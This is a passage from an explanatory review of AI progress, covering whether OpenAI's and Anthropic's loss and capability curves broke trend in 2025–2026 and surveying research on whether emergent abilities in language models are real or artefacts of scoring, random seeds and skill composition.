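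OpenAI acknowledges that its set of held-out code is small, and Toby Ord worries that the shape of the chart is an artefact of the measurement. One criticism is that the test consists of code, and developers have been training recent models more heavily on code, so loss on code would fall faster than loss on everything else.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tested this idea on 19 reasoning models whose weights are public, by measuring how well their base models (the versions that come out of pretraining) predicted code, web pages and a mixture of other text, all written after the models' training data ended. The results on the three kinds of text were strongly correlated, and which kind was used made little difference to the relationship between loss and ECI score. This makes Ord's worry less pressing but doesn't remove it. The models date from January 2025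 to July 2026 and come from many developers, so the results can't show whether OpenAI in particular changed its mix of training data in early 2026.

Even if the measurements are right, the break may reflect OpenAI's recovery from earlier problems with pretraining. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had tried and failed for two years to scale up pretraining. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary research, and then quickly trained a few larger models with computing power it had already built up. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would be enough time for this, since outsiders usually estimate that the biggest training runs take three or four months.

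A recovery that only returned to the old trend would not count as a jump under AI Impacts' method. Cotra and colleagues included the stalled years when they fitted the early slope, so the later progress looks more exceptional than it would against a trend from before the stall. gw considers catch-up the leading explanation but does not claim to have proved it. Models released over the next year or so should help to test it. If OpenAI is working through a backlog of research, loss should fall more slowly once it has caught up, whereas a lasting change in slope would continue.

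Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same data plotted against the computing power used in training, rather than against dates. This would help show whether OpenAI simply trained bigger models or also found better methods. The new models would fall on the old curve relating loss to computing power if they were only bigger, and below it if the methods had also improved.

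Anthropic published its own loss curve on December 4, 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that it runs from Claude 1 to the company's latest internal models. Loss falls over time at both companies, but each measured it on its own data and in its own units, so readers can compare the shapes of the curves, including when each steepens, but not which company's models predict text better. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, considers loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that it leaves out reinforcement learning.

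### Anthropic since October 2025

METR also looked for a change in the pace of progress at Anthropic. Its staff worked at the company for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, conducted about fifteen interviews and studied unpublished data on benchmarks and training. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on clearly specified tasks.

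The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, which adds internal benchmarks and has its own scale. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval assumes METR's main analysis was right. When METR tried other reasonable choices, its estimates ranged from 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9.

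METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR suggested that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

A third explanation is that Anthropic went through the same speed-up as OpenAI, but later. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) looks at each company's best ECI scores separately. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's stayed the same until late 2025 and then roughly doubled too. The whole field's acceleration in 2024 came from OpenAI, which overtook its competitors and then set the pace. Since each company sped up once, nostalgebraist suggests that both speed-ups may have the same cause, the large-scale use of reinforcement learning for reasoning.

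This would fit METR's lower figure for all developers, because Anthropic would have been catching up with a rate that others had already reached. But Anthropic released a model with a reasoning mode, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, well before its rate changed. The explanation works only if Anthropic greatly expanded this kind of training later that year, and the public scores alone can't show whether it did.

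Combined revenue can grow at an accelerating rate even when no single company's does. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rose, the overall growth rate moved towards tenfold, as it would have even if neither company's growth rate had changed. A chart of the best available model can mislead in a similar way when one company takes the lead from another.

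Anthropic's break could have been a change in slope or mostly a jump in level. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that someone looking only at public models could see a single step up at Claude Mythos Preview, with the same rate of progress before and after it. Mowshowitz thinks the unreleased models in METR's data rule this out, because they continue well above the old slope.

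dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found a compromise. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also matches the points well, so part of what METR measured as a faster rate may have been a one-off gain. The internal models may add less evidence than they seem to, since two of them share dates with public models. dprkay takes them to be other versions of those same models. With so few independent points, the data can show fairly clearly that Anthropic got ahead of its old trend, but not how to divide the gain between a jump and a new rate.

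METR guesses that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, by helping Anthropic's staff with their research. It calls this judgement substantially uncertain and thinks other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. If nostalgebraist is right about the cause, 80% is too high for the early part of the period, when ordinary improvements in training would explain most of the change. METR had evidence that nostalgebraist lacked, but outsiders have to take the 80% largely on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they read one into ambiguous data.

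### Why the breaks fall on different dates

OpenAI's loss hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but the ECI rose faster during that time. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models, with GPT-4.5 as the exception. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. The biggest break in capability falls between these two models, although their loss would place them in the same period.

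In 2026 the pattern reversed. Loss fell much faster, but there was no matching break in the ECI or in METR's own capability index. On December 5, three METR researchers suggested that the gap arises because models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article. Loss measures the prediction of one token at a time, but a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers a benchmark question. A model could therefore predict each token much better but gain less than expected on the whole problem if it makes poorer use of the extra length. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual research.

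Ivanov's results suggest roughly how much progress a chart of loss leaves out. Ivanov fitted a formula that predicts a model's ECI score from its base model's loss and its release date, and it accounted for 90% of the variation in scores among the 19 open models. For models with the same loss, scores rose 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. Just over half of the progress (52%, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%) therefore came from something other than better pretraining, most likely better post-training. Ivanov is unsure whether the same proportion holds for the leading companies' closed models.

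If it is anywhere near half for OpenAI, its capability scores could have risen fairly steadily from 2024 onwards even though the main source of the gains changed. Reinforcement learning would have driven most of them until early 2026, and better pretraining would have added more after that. The ECI can rise in a straight line even when the sources of progress change abruptly, as long as one speeds up as another slows down. A forecaster who extends the line is assuming that some source will keep speeding up enough to offset any slowdown in the others.

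## Are sudden abilities produced by the way they are scored?

An index that averages many tests can hide an abrupt change in one of them, but a single test can also make a gradual improvement look abrupt. The dispute over emergent abilities is largely about how often gradual improvements have been mistaken for abrupt ones in this way.

### The 2022 definition

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. They argued that nobody could therefore predict such an ability just by extrapolating from the smaller models.

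On a test of adding and subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute. The score then rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² arithmetic operations, in a model with 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models showed a similar rise, but only at about 10²³ operations and 68 billion parameters.

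Wei and colleagues collected dozens of such cases. In one, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of what words mean in a sentence. GPT-3's developers suggested that its design might be the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance without the redesign they had proposed, mainly because it was much larger. GPT-3's failure was therefore poor evidence that a larger model would also fail.

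The threshold for an ability could vary between models, though. A version of PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tasks where models two or three times its size had not, perhaps because Google had trained it on better data.

Wei and colleagues also thought scoring might partly explain sudden abilities. On six of the tasks, they measured the probability each model gave to the correct answer and found that small models were improving while their scores stayed near chance. But they thought all-or-nothing scoring of long answers was at best an incomplete explanation, because sudden rises also appeared on multiple-choice questions, where there are no partly correct answers to credit.

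### Re-scoring the same answers

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that scoring could explain much more than that. Suppose an answer has five symbols and earns a mark only if all five are right. If the model gets each symbol right with probability *p*, and its mistakes are independent of each other, then

probability that the whole answer is right = *p*⁵

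The table works this out for four models, and adds a task with 20-symbol answers.

| Accuracy per symbol | Average mistakes in five symbols | Five-symbol answer fully right | 20-symbol answer fully right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 | 3% | about one in a million |
| 80% | 1 | 33% | 1% |
| 95% | 0.25 | 77% | 36% |
| 99% | 0.05 | 95% | 82% |

Raising a model's accuracy on each symbol from 50% to 80% removes more than half of its mistakes, but someone who needs 20-symbol answers would hardly notice, because the model still gets 99 in 100 of them wrong. Raising it again to 95% takes the success rate on those answers from 1% to 36%. This jump doesn't require any special change inside the model. A small test exaggerates the effect, since a model that is right once in a million times will almost certainly score zero on a hundred questions.

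Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that real mistakes are not independent, so they checked the idea on real answers. They had GPT-3 models of different sizes multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When only a fully correct answer counted, performance on the longer answers rose sharply with size. When they scored the same answers by edit distance, which is the number of symbols someone would have to add, delete or change to correct the answer, performance improved smoothly. They also wrote more test questions and found that even the smallest models got some answers fully right, more often than they would by chance.

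For other models, Schaeffer and colleagues had to rely on published results. Many of the claimed emergent abilities came from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of those abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other gives full credit if the model assigns the highest probability to the correct option and no credit otherwise. When they re-scored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the truth, the sudden rises disappeared.

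Researchers have deliberately made an ability appear suddenly by changing how they scored it. They trained small networks to compress and then reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the reconstructions with an error below a chosen cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the ability all at once.

The photograph experiment proves that scoring alone can make an ability seem to appear suddenly, and the arithmetic results show that it did so in one of the best-known cases. The 92% figure is weaker evidence because it shows only which scoring rules the sudden abilities appeared under. Some of them might still look sudden under another rule, and Schaeffer and colleagues could check that directly only where they had the models' answers.

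### What partial credit leaves out

In an article by Stanford's AI institute, HAI, Schaeffer says that the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric. But the paper itself says that language models may have some genuinely emergent abilities, and that the best scoring rule arguably depends on what people want.

Often an answer is useful only if all of it is correct. A payment with one wrong digit in the account number goes to the wrong account, and a program with one wrong character may not run. In these cases, the sharp curve correctly shows when the model became useful, which is the practical threshold from the first section. The smooth curve shows that the model was improving before then, and someone tracking it might have anticipated the threshold.

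Partial credit can also reward something other than the ability being tested. A model could get more digits of a sum right by learning how long the answer should be and estimating its first digit, without learning to carry. Its edit distance would improve steadily even if it later learned to carry suddenly. The smooth curves for GPT-3 therefore don't show whether addition itself developed gradually.

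### Thresholds in pretraining loss

Some abilities still have a clear starting point when the scoring is continuous. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models, ranging from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and compared them by pretraining loss instead of size.

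On eight of their twelve tests, performance improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, every model stayed at the level of guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. Those four were MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), a similar Chinese test called C-Eval, and two sets of math word problems, one in English and one in Chinese. A small model with a lot of training did about as well as a larger one with less, if their losses were equal. This may partly explain why Wei and colleagues found different size thresholds for different families of models.

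To test the scoring explanation, Du and colleagues measured the probability that models assigned to the correct option on MMLU and C-Eval. That probability also stayed flat until the loss reached the threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, but they argue that this was not progress on the task. On four-option questions, a model that always assigns option A a probability of 100% gets an average Brier score of 1.5, where lower is better. A model that assigns every option 25% gets 0.75. Neither model's answers depend on the questions, so an improvement from 1.5 to 0.75 shows only that the model has stopped being overconfident.

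Du and colleagues suspect that this explains the smooth LaMDA curves, and that only the largest LaMDA model did better than chance. This part of their reply is less certain, because they had to guess how Schaeffer and colleagues had adjusted the scores for the number of options. Still, a continuous score can improve smoothly even when the ability does not improve.

Performance starts to improve when loss falls below the threshold of 2.2, and it climbs gradually from there. These results therefore don't support the crashing-wave picture, in which models go quickly from failure to reliable success. The figure of 2.2 depends on the training text and the tokenizer, and nobody can look for it on OpenAI's or Anthropic's loss curve.

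It is also unclear what the models learned at the threshold on MMLU. Other research suggests that MMLU scores jump when a model learns how to answer multiple-choice questions, which it could do without learning any more history or law. Du and colleagues partly answer this by pointing out that RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved from the beginning. They think the two tests differ because of how hard their questions are.

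### The same training with a different seed

Nearly all of these curves use a single model at each size. Training involves chance because the developer sets the initial weights at random and usually shuffles the data. A number called the random seed determines both. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained hundreds of small models that differed only in their seeds.

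In one experiment, 200 models of each size learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and one that had not. On a similar counting task, the researchers could pick one random seed for which performance jumped at a certain size and another for which it rose steadily.

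Suppose, to take invented numbers, that a successful model scores 90% and a failed one 5%, and that larger models succeed more often.

| Share of models that succeed | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 5% |
| 40% | 39% | 5% |
| 60% | 56% | 90% |
| 80% | 73% | 90% |

The average rises by the same amount each time, but the most common score jumps from 5% to 90%. Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern in their addition models, where the most common score rose sharply at a certain size while the share of successful models grew fairly gradually.

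All-or-nothing scoring did not produce this split, because the two groups remained when the researchers graded each answer on a continuous measure, how badly the model had predicted its hardest symbol. Models also needed a minimum size to succeed. Those with one layer never solved the longer sums, although they were perfect on sums of familiar length. Successful models appeared abruptly at three layers, but most models of that size still failed, so someone who trained only one model at each size would probably overestimate the minimum.

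Repeating the experiment with large models would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues instead took Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model with 500 million parameters, replaced its final layers with random numbers 80 times, and retrained each version on news articles mixed with exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the data, some versions scored near zero and others scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. The main difference was whether a version had relearned to give its answer in the right form. Every version relearned this when the model had 1.5 billion parameters. This is weaker evidence than the addition experiment because the models were relearning a fairly shallow skill that most of the network had already been trained for.

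If large models behave like the small ones, both sides of the original dispute are partly right. Each model either has the ability or lacks it, even under continuous scoring, but the chance of having it rises gradually with size. Companies rarely train a leading model twice, so outsiders can't tell whether a new ability came from the model's size or a lucky random seed.

### Inserting attention patterns early

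Language models have components called attention heads, which control how much the model draws on each earlier word or symbol when it predicts the next one. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that models acquire some abilities suddenly because their attention heads suddenly learn which earlier words or symbols to draw on.

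The researchers studied five sizes of Pythia, a family of public models whose developers saved copies throughout training. The models ranged from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. One task was to continue a repeated sequence. For example, given a count up to 9 and then a second count up to 8, the model should predict 9. The probability of the right answer stayed very low for much of training, then jumped between one saved copy and the next. These copies were usually 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000.

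Neither explanation in Schaeffer and colleagues' paper fits this case. The answer is a single symbol, so there are no probabilities to multiply, and the researchers plotted the probability itself, so there is no pass/fail threshold. Models learned the task at different times depending on the random seed, but larger models learned it earlier on average. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned it, while some smaller models never did.

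As the ability appeared, certain heads went from spreading their attention roughly evenly to concentrating it on a few positions. One attended to the previous symbol, and another to the symbol to be copied. To test whether this change caused the improvement, Baherwani and colleagues ran the later copy of a model on the task and recorded each head's attention pattern. They then ran the earlier copy, which still failed, and replaced its heads' patterns one at a time with those from the later copy. When they replaced the patterns of the 16 heads that had made the most difference, all at once, the earlier copy gave the right answer a high probability, although its weights had not changed. Replacing fewer patterns had less effect, so the ability depended on several heads together.

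The experiment shows that the earlier model could already do most of the computation and mainly lacked the right attention patterns. The two copies of the model came from neighbouring points in training, so the experiment does not show that the ability had been dormant for long. The inserted patterns also came from a model that had already solved the same example, so they supplied much of the answer.

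A further experiment suggests why the change is so abrupt. The researchers trained small models on puzzles in which each answer depended on a few positions in a string. With 16 positions, loss stayed flat for long periods and then dropped each time the model found the right positions for another part of the answer. With 32 positions, the models failed to learn most versions of the puzzle within 10,000 steps. When the researchers nudged the models' attention heads towards the right positions, the models learned the 16-position puzzle almost at once. Models with more heads also learned better, perhaps because each head searches separately for a useful pattern.

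These are the clearest cases of sudden abilities that are not produced by the scoring. But they are very simple abilities in models with fewer than a billion parameters, and Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether more sophisticated abilities develop in the same way.

### How sudden steps could make a smooth curve

If models learn in sudden steps, it may seem strange that their pretraining loss falls so smoothly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, offer an explanation. They suppose that a model's knowledge consists of separate pieces, or quanta, such as a fact or a simple procedure, and that a model either has a given quantum or does not. Models learn the most commonly useful quanta first. If the *k*th most common quantum is useful with a frequency proportional to *k*^−(*α* + 1), then after a model has learned *n* of them,

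remaining avoidable loss ∝ *n*^−*α*

The remaining loss comes from the quanta the model has not yet learned, and adding up their frequencies gives this smooth curve. For the Pythia models, Michaud and colleagues estimated *α* at about 0.083. At that value, the thousandth quantum is useful only about 1/1,800 as often as the first, so the average loss would hardly change even if a model learned it instantly.

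They built a set of 500 small puzzles in which this happens. Each puzzle asked whether the number of ones in three particular places in a string was odd or even, and some puzzles came up much more often than others. Loss on each puzzle stayed flat and then dropped, at different times for different puzzles, while the average loss fell smoothly.

So a smooth loss curve is not evidence about whether a model's individual abilities developed gradually or suddenly, because either process could produce it. When Michaud and colleagues looked at individual predictions by the Pythia models, they found some that improved abruptly at a particular model size, but most improved at several sizes. They can explain this if most predictions draw on many quanta, but they admit that gradual learning might be a simpler explanation. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns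 comes in discrete pieces. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) keeps the quanta but suggests that networks learn many of them gradually and at the same time.

Michaud and colleagues also worried that the abrupt cases might be noise, and suggested training with several seeds to find out. Baherwani and colleagues did this for a few tasks. The jumps within individual models were real, but they came at different times for different seeds, so an average over many models would look smoother. This supports the quanta hypothesis for those skills, but it is still unknown how much of what a large model learns is like them.

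### A sharp rise is not yet emergence

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell think much of this dispute misuses the word "emergence". They cite *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of about 100 papers, most of which use the word for abilities that appear abruptly as models or their training data grow. In their view, even a jump that appeared under every scoring method would not be enough to show emergence. For example, a computer program may go from useless to working perfectly when someone adds the last loop, but only because the program is now complete.

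Krakauer and colleagues also doubt the popular comparison of sudden abilities to water freezing or boiling. Temperature is a single quantity that an experimenter can raise or lower, whereas the "scale" of a language model combines a huge number of weights with a huge body of human-written text, and training adjusts each weight towards a goal. If training in effect programmed an ability into the network, they would hardly call it emergent.

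As the first section explained, they require a new and simpler internal representation. One of their candidates is a network that researchers trained on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. It seemed to form an internal picture of the board, with no jump and no increase in size. This is uncertain, because another study found that the picture might be a large collection of rules of thumb.

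By this standard, neither Wei and colleagues' curves nor Schaeffer and colleagues' re-scoring can settle whether an ability is emergent, since both measure only the models' answers. The attention experiment comes closer, because it shows that a particular change inside the network helped cause a sudden improvement. The pattern for copying a sequence is also fairly compact and works on more than one sequence. But Baherwani and colleagues did not look inside models while the models were learning arithmetic or beginning to pass exams, the abilities that started the argument.

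## Can skills that improve gradually combine into an ability that appears suddenly?

The copying task that Baherwani and colleagues studied needed two attention patterns at once. Many useful tasks likewise need several skills together. In the simplest model, the skills are independent and all of them have to work, so the chance of success is the product of each skill's chance of working. This is the same calculation as for an answer whose symbols must all be right, except that the skills may improve at different times.

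Suppose someone photographs a restaurant bill and asks an AI system to list what each person owes in a particular layout. The system reads the photograph correctly 90% of the time, gets the sums right 90% of the time, and follows the layout instructions 20% of the time. It therefore succeeds on 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2, or 16%, of bills. Improving its arithmetic to 99% would raise the success rate to only 18%, while improving its instruction-following to 90% would raise it to 73%. A developer who improved the arithmetic first and the instruction-following second would see the success rate rise from 16% to 18% and then to 80%, and might well conclude that the second improvement had created the ability.

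The weakest skill gets this credit even when all the skills matter equally. In the next table, all three skills start at 20% and rise to 90% one at a time.

| Skills raised to 90% | Success on the whole task | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | – |
| One | 3.6% | 2.8 |
| Two | 16.2% | 12.6 |
| All three | 72.9% | 56.7 |

These figures are the same whatever order the skills improve in, so whichever skill improves last seems to supply 57 of the 72 points. The system goes from almost never succeeding to succeeding most of the time, which meets the simplest of the four tests for a new category. But the ability fails the unpredictability test, because anyone who had measured the three skills could have calculated the result in advance.

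### Whether skills interact depends on the scale

Statisticians say that two ingredients interact if the effect of one depends on the level of the other. In the table, the skills interact strongly, since the same improvement is worth 3 points or 57 depending on what else the system can do. On a logarithmic scale, however, the product becomes a sum:

ln(success) = ln(*p*₁) + ln(*p*₂) + ln(*p*₃)

Each improvement multiplies the success rate by 4.5, which adds about 1.5 to its logarithm whether it comes first or last, so the skills don't interact on the logarithmic scale. The ECI and METR's time horizon are based on a third scale, log-odds, or ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)). On that scale, the three improvements add 1.5, 1.6 and 2.6, so the skills interact moderately.

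Claims that reasoning and vision "multiply each other" are therefore incomplete without a stated scale. Some interactions remain under any rescaling that keeps the scores in order. This is true when neither skill achieves anything alone but the two together do, or when one skill helps if the other is present and hurts if it is absent. But a score of zero on a small test does not prove that a system achieves nothing.

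### What a proper test needs

To measure an interaction between two ingredients, a researcher needs four models that are otherwise alike: one with neither ingredient, one with each alone, and one with both. Three ingredients require eight models. For two,

interaction = (both − A only) − (B only − neither)

Suppose a model scores 4% with neither ingredient, 18% with either one alone, and 81% with both. The interaction is 49 percentage points (81 − 18 − 18 + 4). If the researcher uses logarithms of the scores in the same formula, the interaction is zero, as the product model predicts. If the model with both ingredients scored 95% instead, the interaction would be positive even on the logarithmic scale. A score of 40% would suggest that something else was limiting the model, such as difficulty in using the two skills together.

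AI companies usually improve many things between one release and the next. For any two of these improvements, outsiders see only a model with neither and a model with both. Those two scores can't show whether the improvements interact, whatever scale is used. Most researchers who study composition use small models or artificial tasks, where they can measure the component skills separately and see how well the model combines them. This is cheaper than training a model for each combination of improvements.

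### An image generator that learned colour last

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, trained small image generators on pictures of single shapes. Each shape was a circle or a triangle, red or blue, and large or small, which makes eight combinations. The training pictures showed only the large red circle and the three combinations that differ from it in one property. The researchers then asked the generators for the other four. The hardest was the small blue triangle, which differs from every training picture in at least two properties.

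By the fourth pass through the training data, the model drew roughly the right shapes and sizes, but for several more passes it made most things red, the most common colour in the data. It learned to use blue for the easier new combinations at about the 20th pass. It learned to draw small blue triangles at about the 40th, and its accuracy score for them rose suddenly.

The suddenness comes partly from the scoring. Okawa and colleagues used three classifiers to estimate the probability that a picture had the right shape, colour and size, and multiplied the three probabilities together. An additive measure of the same pictures rose smoothly. The researchers call that smoothness deceptive, which is reasonable, since someone who asks for a small blue triangle has no use for a small red one. The separate curves for shape, colour and size are more informative than either total. They show that colour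 was the last skill the model needed, so this is a real example of a final skill seeming to create an ability.

Okawa and colleagues also worked out how such abilities would arrive over time. Suppose a model has the same chance, *p*, of learning each of *n* skills at every step of training, and never forgets one. The chance that it has learned all of them by step *t* is

(1 − (1 − *p*)^*t*)^*n*

If *p* is 5%, the model has an even chance of knowing a given skill after 14 steps, all of ten given skills after 53, and all of a hundred after 97. Tasks that need more skills take longer to learn, but the time grows only with the logarithm of the number of skills. Okawa and colleagues infer that a model that kept training would eventually have an explosion of capabilities, as it became able to combine its skills in more and more ways.

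That formula assumes that combining skills requires no additional learning, which was not always true for the image generators. With a less helpful set of training pictures, the model learned to associate small size with triangles, and drew small triangles when it should have drawn small circles. Further training on the missing combinations did not fix this, and sometimes made the model forget what it had already learned.

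### Combinations that nobody wrote down

Language models draw on far more than three skills. In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) tried to calculate how soon after learning individual skills a model should be able to combine them. They assume that understanding any piece of text requires a few randomly chosen skills, and that a model's mistakes decrease in proportion to its excess loss, the part of its loss that a perfect predictor would avoid. Under a published scaling law, making both a model and its training data ten times larger roughly halves the excess loss.

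The main argument starts by joining the pieces of text in pairs and counting a pair as failed if the model makes a mistake in either half. The larger model makes half as many mistakes per piece, but each pair has two chances to go wrong, so it fails on about as many pairs as the smaller model failed on single pieces. Each pair also uses twice as many skills, which can be regrouped into random pairs of skills. The theory's guarantees about single skills in the smaller model therefore apply to pairs of skills in the larger one. A second tenfold increase in scale extends them to groups of four, and a third to groups of eight.

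The product model gives nearly the same answer when skills are already good. An AI model that fails 10% of the time on each skill fails on 19% of pairs. If its failure rate on each skill halves to 5%, it fails on just under 10% of pairs.

On this theory, competence at combinations grows almost as fast as competence at single skills, so combined abilities need not appear suddenly. Arora and Goyal prefer the phrase "slow emergence", because most tasks improve gradually as models and data grow. A model would also master a surprising number of combinations it had never seen. With 10,000 skills there are around 10³² groups of eight. In Arora and Goyal's illustration, a model trained on ten trillion (10¹³) tokens would be proficient in most of these groups, although its training text could contain only a minute fraction of them.

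The weakest assumption is probably that skills are mixed at random, since tax guides, for example, use arithmetic much more often than metaphor. The guarantees also cover only text like the training data, and even there a model could fail to learn some skills and combinations.

In *Skill-Mix*, Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) tested combinations of skills directly. They listed 101 language skills and 100 fairly rare topics, picked a few skills and a topic at random, and asked a model for a very short text on that topic that used all the chosen skills. One request was for two sentences about sewing that contained a metaphor, a red herring and an argument of the form "if P then Q; P; therefore Q". The researchers needed more than seven minutes on average to answer a four-skill request themselves. GPT-4 graded the texts, and the researchers spot-checked its grades.

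The table gives GPT-4's results as a writer. The third column shows the product model's prediction, which is the average success rate per skill raised to the power of the number of skills.

| Skills requested | Average success per skill | Product model's prediction | Texts with every skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96% | 92% | 97% |
| 3 | 88% | 68% | 70% |
| 4 | 88% | 60% | 55% |
| 5 | 86% | 47% | 38% |
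| 6 | 84% | 35% | 29% |

The product comes fairly close, though the comparison is rough because Yu and colleagues kept the best of three attempts on each measure. But the skills are clearly not independent, since GPT-4 succeeded at each one less often when it had to fit in more of the others. If it had still succeeded at each skill 96% of the time, it would have included all six in 78% of its texts, but it did so in only 29%. Crowding may explain some of this gap, because each text had to have fewer sentences than skills. Even so, someone who had tested GPT-4 only on pairs of skills would have badly overestimated its performance on groups of six.

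Yu and colleagues also estimated how many of GPT-4's successes could have had a precedent in its training data. They removed the most common skills and gave GPT-4 no credit for a skill that its answer mentioned by name. GPT-4 still earned full marks on 12% of five-skill requests and 8% of six-skill requests. The researchers used the frequency of the skills and topics in a large public collection of text to calculate that existing passages could cover at most about 7% of the possible five-skill requests and 0.1% of the six-skill ones. Most of the six-skill successes were therefore probably new combinations. The researchers assumed that the skills occur independently in ordinary writing, but could check this only for pairs.

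A loose comparison with Arora and Goyal's theory is less encouraging. The theory predicts that a tenfold increase in scale should make groups of four skills about as easy as pairs had been. Meta's LLaMA-2 model with 7 billion parameters earned full marks on 5% of pairs, but the 70-billion version earned them on none of the groups of four. This is not a fair test, because both models had the same training data and the theory is about understanding text, whereas Skill-Mix requires writing it.

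### Many small facts that join up

Gradual learning can produce an abrupt change in ways other than multiplying success rates. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024) attributes such a change to a large number of separate facts suddenly connecting. The researchers trained small language models on an invented language with 900 entities, such as people and objects, and 18,000 properties. The entities and properties fell into ten classes, and an entity could have only properties from its own class. For example, a man could be tall, but a telephone could not walk.

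The models learned the grammar within about 100 training steps. At about 1,000 steps they suddenly learned which subjects, verbs and objects could go together. Soon afterwards they improved sharply at two narrower tasks, unscrambling sentences and building a sentence around given words. Lubana and colleagues argue that "emergence" should mean a sudden improvement in several tasks at once that happens because the model has learned a general structure the tasks share. This definition is stricter than Wei and colleagues' and closer to the one Krakauer and colleagues want.

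The models took longer to learn which descriptions suited which entities. Imagine drawing a line between an entity and a description whenever the two appear together in training. Early on, the lines form many small, separate clusters. Physicists who study percolation, the way that random links join up into a network, know that most of the clusters merge quite abruptly once the number of lines passes about

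√(number of entities × number of properties)

A class in this language had 90 entities and 1,800 properties, so the merger should happen with only about 400 of the 162,000 possible lines. Once two entities belong to the same large cluster, a model can guess that a description it has seen with one will also suit the other. Memorised pairs could have given the models a score of at most about 20% at that stage, and the models went on to reach 30–35%, so they did go beyond what they had seen.

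The theory predicts that the change should come twice as late with four times as many properties. When Lubana and colleagues tested this, the point at which models began to generalise about descriptions moved as predicted, but the models began to unscramble descriptive sentences about eight times as late. The researchers have no explanation for this larger delay, and its size changed again when they doubled the number of entities. The theory therefore predicts when the general structure appears, but not when a task that depends on it will start to improve.

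The change was also milder than the word "transition" suggests. The score for descriptions had been flat, and afterwards it climbed gradually with the logarithm of the amount of data. A forecaster would have seen the slope change and had time to react.

### The order of skills in pretraining

These experiments used tiny models or artificial tasks. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (April 2026), Liu, Sun and colleagues looked for similar patterns in public language models with between 410 million and 13 billion parameters. They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "running" or translating a word, and 38 composite tasks. Most of the composite tasks chained simple operations together, as in turning "run" into "RUNNING". They then tested about 20 saved copies of each model from different points in pretraining, and noted when the model's accuracy on each task first passed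 a fixed threshold.

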